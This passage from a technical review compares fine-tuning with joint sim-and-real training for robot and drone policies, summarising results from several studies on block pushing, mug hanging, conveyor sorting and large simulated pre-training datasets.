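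A Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward from each possible steering command, learned from 17 million data points in the simulator. The real drone then flew with it along one corridor for an hour, which gave 14,000 data points.

Their own method trained different parts of the model on the two datasets. They froze the Q-function's image layers and attached a new network, which predicts from the image features and a planned series of commands whether the drone will crash in the next three seconds. They trained only this new network on the real flights. The table shows the results of five flights per method along a corridor that was not in the real data. The longest possible flight was 86 seconds.

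| Method | Median seconds before a crash | Spread of the middle half of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function, simulator only | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Q-function, all weights fine-tuned on real flights | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| Q-function, fine-tuned with image layers frozen | 6.5 | 66.5 |
| Crash predictor, real flights only | 7.8 | 30.0 |
| Crash predictor, image layers trained on photographs | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Crash predictor, image layers from the simulator | 85.8 | 2.5 |

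Fine-tuning made the drone inconsistent. Some of its flights lasted longer than the simulator-only drone's, but its typical flight was much shorter. Five flights are too few to rank the methods whose drones crashed within ten seconds, but the 85.8-second result is too far above the others to be luck.

The Q-function with frozen image layers still crashed after a median of 6.5 seconds, so freezing those layers was not enough. The larger change was using the real flights to train a crash predictor instead of a Q-function. A Q-function learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, which can be unstable with little data, whereas the crash predictor learns directly from what happened. The best-performing method also trains in two stages, so the study is evidence against one way of fine-tuning, not against pre-training in simulation.

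The task used to train the image layers also affected the results. Layers trained only to compress and reconstruct the simulator's images gave a median of 21 seconds. With the full method, the drone later succeeded in most trials in a curved and a zig-zag corridor, but it sometimes hit a glass door. The real data contained no glass doors, and in the simulator the drone could fly through many of them.

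### Pushing a block across a table

Wei and colleagues compared fine-tuning with joint training directly. They trained diffusion policies, networks that start from a random movement and refine it step by step into a plausible one. A person recorded 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. In joint training, they weighted the real data by *α* and the simulated data by 1 − *α*, and tried several values of *α* for each combination of datasets.

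| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | no improvement |

Simulated data raised success sevenfold with 10 real demonstrations and nearly twofold with 50. Choosing the best value of *α* mattered most with 10 demonstrations. Success fell sharply as *α* approached zero, so even a small share of real data made a large difference.

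The two-stage method pre-trained a policy on the simulated demonstrations alone, then fine-tuned it on the real ones at a tenth of the learning rate and kept the best saved version. Joint training did better. Fine-tuning a jointly trained policy on the real data did not consistently improve it further, perhaps because the policy already handled the real scenes and began to overfit.

With 20 trials per policy, these comparisons are rough, so the researchers repeated them with a second simulator in place of the real robot and up to 200 trials per policy. Joint training again beat fine-tuning. Its gains levelled off as the number of simulated demonstrations grew towards 4,000, and more data from the second simulator raised the level at which they stopped. On held-out demonstrations, the squared error of the predicted movements was roughly proportional to

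*S*^(−0.285) × *T*^(−0.587),

where *S* is the number of cheap demonstrations and *T* the number from the second simulator. Doubling *S* cuts this error by 18 percent and doubling *T* cuts it by 33 percent, so the cheap data would have to grow about fourfold to match one doubling of the target data.

A policy whose cheap simulator had the same physics as the second simulator did 15.5 percent better than one trained with simplified physics. In Jin and colleagues' trials, image quality mattered more, but their robots trained on simulated data alone. Making the cheap simulator's images identical to those of the second simulator helped when both had the same physics. When the physics differed, identical images slightly reduced success, because the two simulators needed different movements and the policy had no way to distinguish them. Success recovered when the researchers added an input that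 named the simulator.

### Similar features that remain distinguishable

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain this result with a formula for the best prediction that joint training can produce. Suppose the network turns each observation into features *z*. Let *R*(*z*) be the average real movement for those features, *S*(*z*) the average simulated one, and *r*(*z*) and *s*(*z*) how common the features are in each dataset. With weight *w* on the real data, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

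[*w r*(*z*) *R*(*z*) + (1 − *w*) *s*(*z*) *S*(*z*)] / [*w r*(*z*) + (1 − *w*) *s*(*z*)].

In an invented example, *w* is 0.5 and the right push is 10 millimetres on the real table but 14 in the simulator because its friction is different. If the real and simulated features overlap completely, *r* and *s* are equal and the prediction is 12, which is wrong both on the table and in the simulator. If the features are entirely separate, the prediction is 10 wherever the robot has real demonstrations, but the simulated data don't help anywhere else. Partial overlap is more useful. Near the real demonstrations, real features might be nine times as common as simulated ones, which gives a prediction of 10.4. In a position that the real demonstrations missed, the proportions might reverse and give 13.6, which is imperfect but better than a guess. A diffusion policy would choose one movement or the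 other in these proportions instead of averaging them.

Joint training works best if the features for real and simulated scenes are close enough to share knowledge and different enough for the network to tell them apart. Lei and colleagues tested this by training policies to fit a nut, hang a mug and tidy a mug away, using 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones per task. In most settings, policies with more similar features for the two kinds of scene succeeded more often, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. A small classifier could still tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly from the same features. Pushing the features apart during training lowered the average success rate from 52 to 47 percent. When only the physics differed and the images looked alike, the correlation could turn negative, which fits Wei and colleagues' result with identical images.

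They then built both properties into training by giving the network a label for the environment and training the rest of its features to look the same for real and simulated scenes. In 90 real trials, 30 per task, this method succeeded 63 times, compared with 46 for plain joint training and 25 for real data alone. These counts use the best of three mixing ratios for each task, which favors the two joint methods. Averaged over all three ratios, the new method succeeded in 54 percent of trials and plain joint training in 39 percent.

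For the two-stage method, they pre-trained on simulated data for about 130,000 steps, then fine-tuned on the target data for about 120,000. They reported the best version of each network.

| Task | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 77% | 92.5% |
| Tidying a mug away | 21.5% | 49.5% |
| Hanging a mug | 22.5% | 26% |

These rates fit the 200 trials that Lei and colleagues ran for each policy in simulation, not the 30 they ran on the real robot, so the "real" data here probably came from a second simulator. With 200 trials, the differences on the first two tasks are too large to be chance, but the difference on the third could be.

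### Objects on a moving belt

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a robot with a five-fingered hand to pick objects off a conveyor belt and sort them by colour. They trained policies on 100 real demonstrations, with or without about 1,500 simulated ones, and varied how well the simulation matched reality. They matched the physical setup by calibrating the cameras and fitting the simulated arm's responses to recordings of the real one. To make the simulated behaviour match too, they adapted human demonstrations to new object positions and belt speeds instead of using movements generated by a planning program.

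Each policy had 50 real trials. In 24, conditions were like those in the real demonstrations. The other 26 had red lighting, a faster belt, new objects or all three, conditions that appeared only in the simulated data. The table gives successes for a network trained from scratch and for a larger one pre-trained on robot demonstrations of other tasks.

| Training data | From scratch: familiar (of 24) | From scratch: unfamiliar (of 26) | Pre-trained: familiar (of 24) | Pre-trained: unfamiliar (of 26) |
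|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 16 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 1,000 real | not tested | not tested | 24 | 17 |
| 100 real + unmatched simulation | 18 | 11 | 22 | 18 |
| 100 real + matched simulation | 23 | 20 | 24 | 21 |

With matched simulation, the network trained from scratch went from 26 successes (52 percent) to 43 (86 percent), and the Wilson intervals for these rates don't overlap. The pre-trained network reached 90 percent (interval 79 to 96) with 100 real and 1,500 matched simulated demonstrations, compared with 82 percent (69 to 90) with 1,000 real ones. The simulated data therefore at least matched 900 extra real demonstrations but did not clearly beat them. Both networks succeeded in every familiar trial, and the difference came entirely from conditions that the real demonstrations lacked.

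For the network trained from scratch, matching the simulated world to the real one raised success by 18 percentage points on average, and matching the simulated behaviour to the real behaviour raised it by 10. Liu and colleagues think the policies copy the real demonstrations where they can and fall back on simulated behaviour elsewhere. In one trial, the robot approached an object as a human operator would, missed it, then accelerated directly along the belt, as the planning program does, and caught it. The real data contained few such recoveries because the researchers had discarded failed attempts. A policy trained on only 10 real demonstrations and unmatched simulated ones picked up an object with the planning program's two-finger pinch and then never let go.

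The researchers present these cases as illustrations because they selected the cases and could not reliably trace a movement to one dataset. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they looked up the training examples closest to each movement their robot made. In a real-world trial, most of these examples came from real demonstrations, although the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. Simulated examples filled the gaps between the real ones.

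### Large simulated pre-training sets

Evidence for the two-stage method comes mainly from much larger datasets. In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 630,000 simulated demonstrations, or 7,433 hours of robot activity, covering 70 tasks in 227 rooms. Eight graphics cards produced about 210 hours of activity a day, at under a third of a cent per demonstration. This simulator is cheap but also has some of the fidelity of a realistic one, because its images are close to photorealistic.

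They pre-trained a copy of π₀, a widely used robot model, on these simulated data alone. They then fine-tuned both the copy and the original, which its developers had pre-trained on a large private collection of real robot recordings. Over five everyday real tasks with 30 trials each, the copy's success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. On four harder tasks, such as folding clothes and unscrewing bottle caps, the two performed about equally well. Pre-training on simulated data therefore worked about as well as pre-training on real data, although both models needed fine-tuning for the new tasks.

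The copy also did better than one pre-trained on RoboCasa, an earlier simulated dataset of 77,000 demonstrations. Its success rate was 60 percent against 50 on simulated tests, but the difference was much larger on two real tasks, with 90 percent against 23 for sorting rubbish and 60 against 13 for passing a bottle. Tian and colleagues credit realistic images and the amount of data, but this comparison can't separate the two. They also tested the effect of removing different parts of their dataset. Without the simple pick-and-place tasks, which made up 31 percent of the data, success on the easier simulated tests fell from 58 to 57 percent. Without the tasks of three or more steps, which made up only 22 percent, it fell to 54. Varied movements seem to matter more than the number of objects the robot picks up.

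*Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) reports results for a robot hand on five tasks, including racking plates and hanging mugs. In every task, pre-trained policies fine-tuned on one to two hours of real demonstrations got further on average than policies trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

Large models can also be trained with both methods. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained two pre-trained robot models on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. They then continued training by trial and error in the simulator, while a second term in the training objective kept the models close to the real demonstrations. The table gives average success rates on four real tasks.

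| Training | OpenVLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated mixture | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Mixture, then practice in simulation with real data | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The mixture did not help on every task. On picking and placing objects, π₀.₅ succeeded in 71.9 percent of trials with real data alone and 68.8 percent with the mixture. Success on this task fell substantially when the second stage left out the real data, and was 6.3 percent when neither stage included it.

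### Why the results differ from optical flow and detection

The contrast is partly due to the size of the realistic set. The second dataset in the optical-flow experiments was large and varied, whereas fifty demonstrations of one task contain many images that are nearly all alike. But size does not explain the detection results, since Bay and colleagues' two-stage detectors kept a slight lead over mixing even with few real photographs.

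A better explanation is that a robot's mistakes affect what it sees next, unlike a detector's mistakes on separate photographs. A robot that pushes a block slightly wrong has to continue from a position that may not appear in any real demonstration. Even a test that starts from a familiar arrangement can therefore soon involve unfamiliar scenes, where fine-tuned stereo networks also lost the most accuracy. Joint training keeps using the simulated examples of those positions until training ends. This explanation fits the recoveries on the conveyor belt and the simulated examples that filled gaps in the block-pushing data.

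Differences between real and simulated movements would by themselves favour fine-tuning. A simulator's label for a car is still right in a real street, but a simulated push may be wrong on a real table. In Li and Zou's linear theory, fine-tuning can remove the error caused by wrong simulated labels, but joint training cannot. The robot policies can largely avoid that error because they can distinguish simulation from reality, unlike a linear model with no input that identifies the environment.

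One result goes against the explanation based on acting. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tested a two-armed robot that stacks bowls under conditions its real data lacked. A policy pre-trained on simulated and human demonstrations, then fine-tuned on 80 real robot recordings, succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75 percent). A policy trained on all three kinds of data at once succeeded in 11 of 20 (55 percent). The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support joint training.

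The type of model matters too. Wei and colleagues and Lei and colleagues trained fairly small networks for one task at a time, so the networks had little other experience to draw on when fine-tuning overwrote what they had learned. Large pre-trained models might lose less, but Tian and colleagues compared pre-training datasets, not training methods, so their trials can't show whether joint training would have done better still. The drone study gives the clearest evidence that the choice of model can matter more than the order of training. The frozen Q-function and the crash predictor both used image layers from the simulator and trained on the same hour of flights, but the Q-function lasted 6.5 seconds and the crash predictor 85.8.

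Researchers also tuned the competing methods unequally. In optical flow, they compared staged training with joint training at only one ratio, an equal mixture. In the robot studies, they tried many mixing ratios but far fewer versions of fine-tuning. The ratio can matter as much as the method. On the nut-fitting task, Lei and colleagues' plain joint training succeeded in 17, 11 and 16 of 30 real trials at three ratios. For 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, they recommend giving real data between 1.6 and 13 percent of the weight, far from an equal mixture.

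Their fine-tuning stage was nearly as long as pre-training, whereas Wang and Deng's was less than 1 percent as long. Reporting the best saved version would have accounted for performance that peaked early, but not for a poor learning rate. A fair comparison would try as many fine-tuning learning rates and lengths as mixing ratios, choose each method's best setting on one set of trials, and count successes on another.
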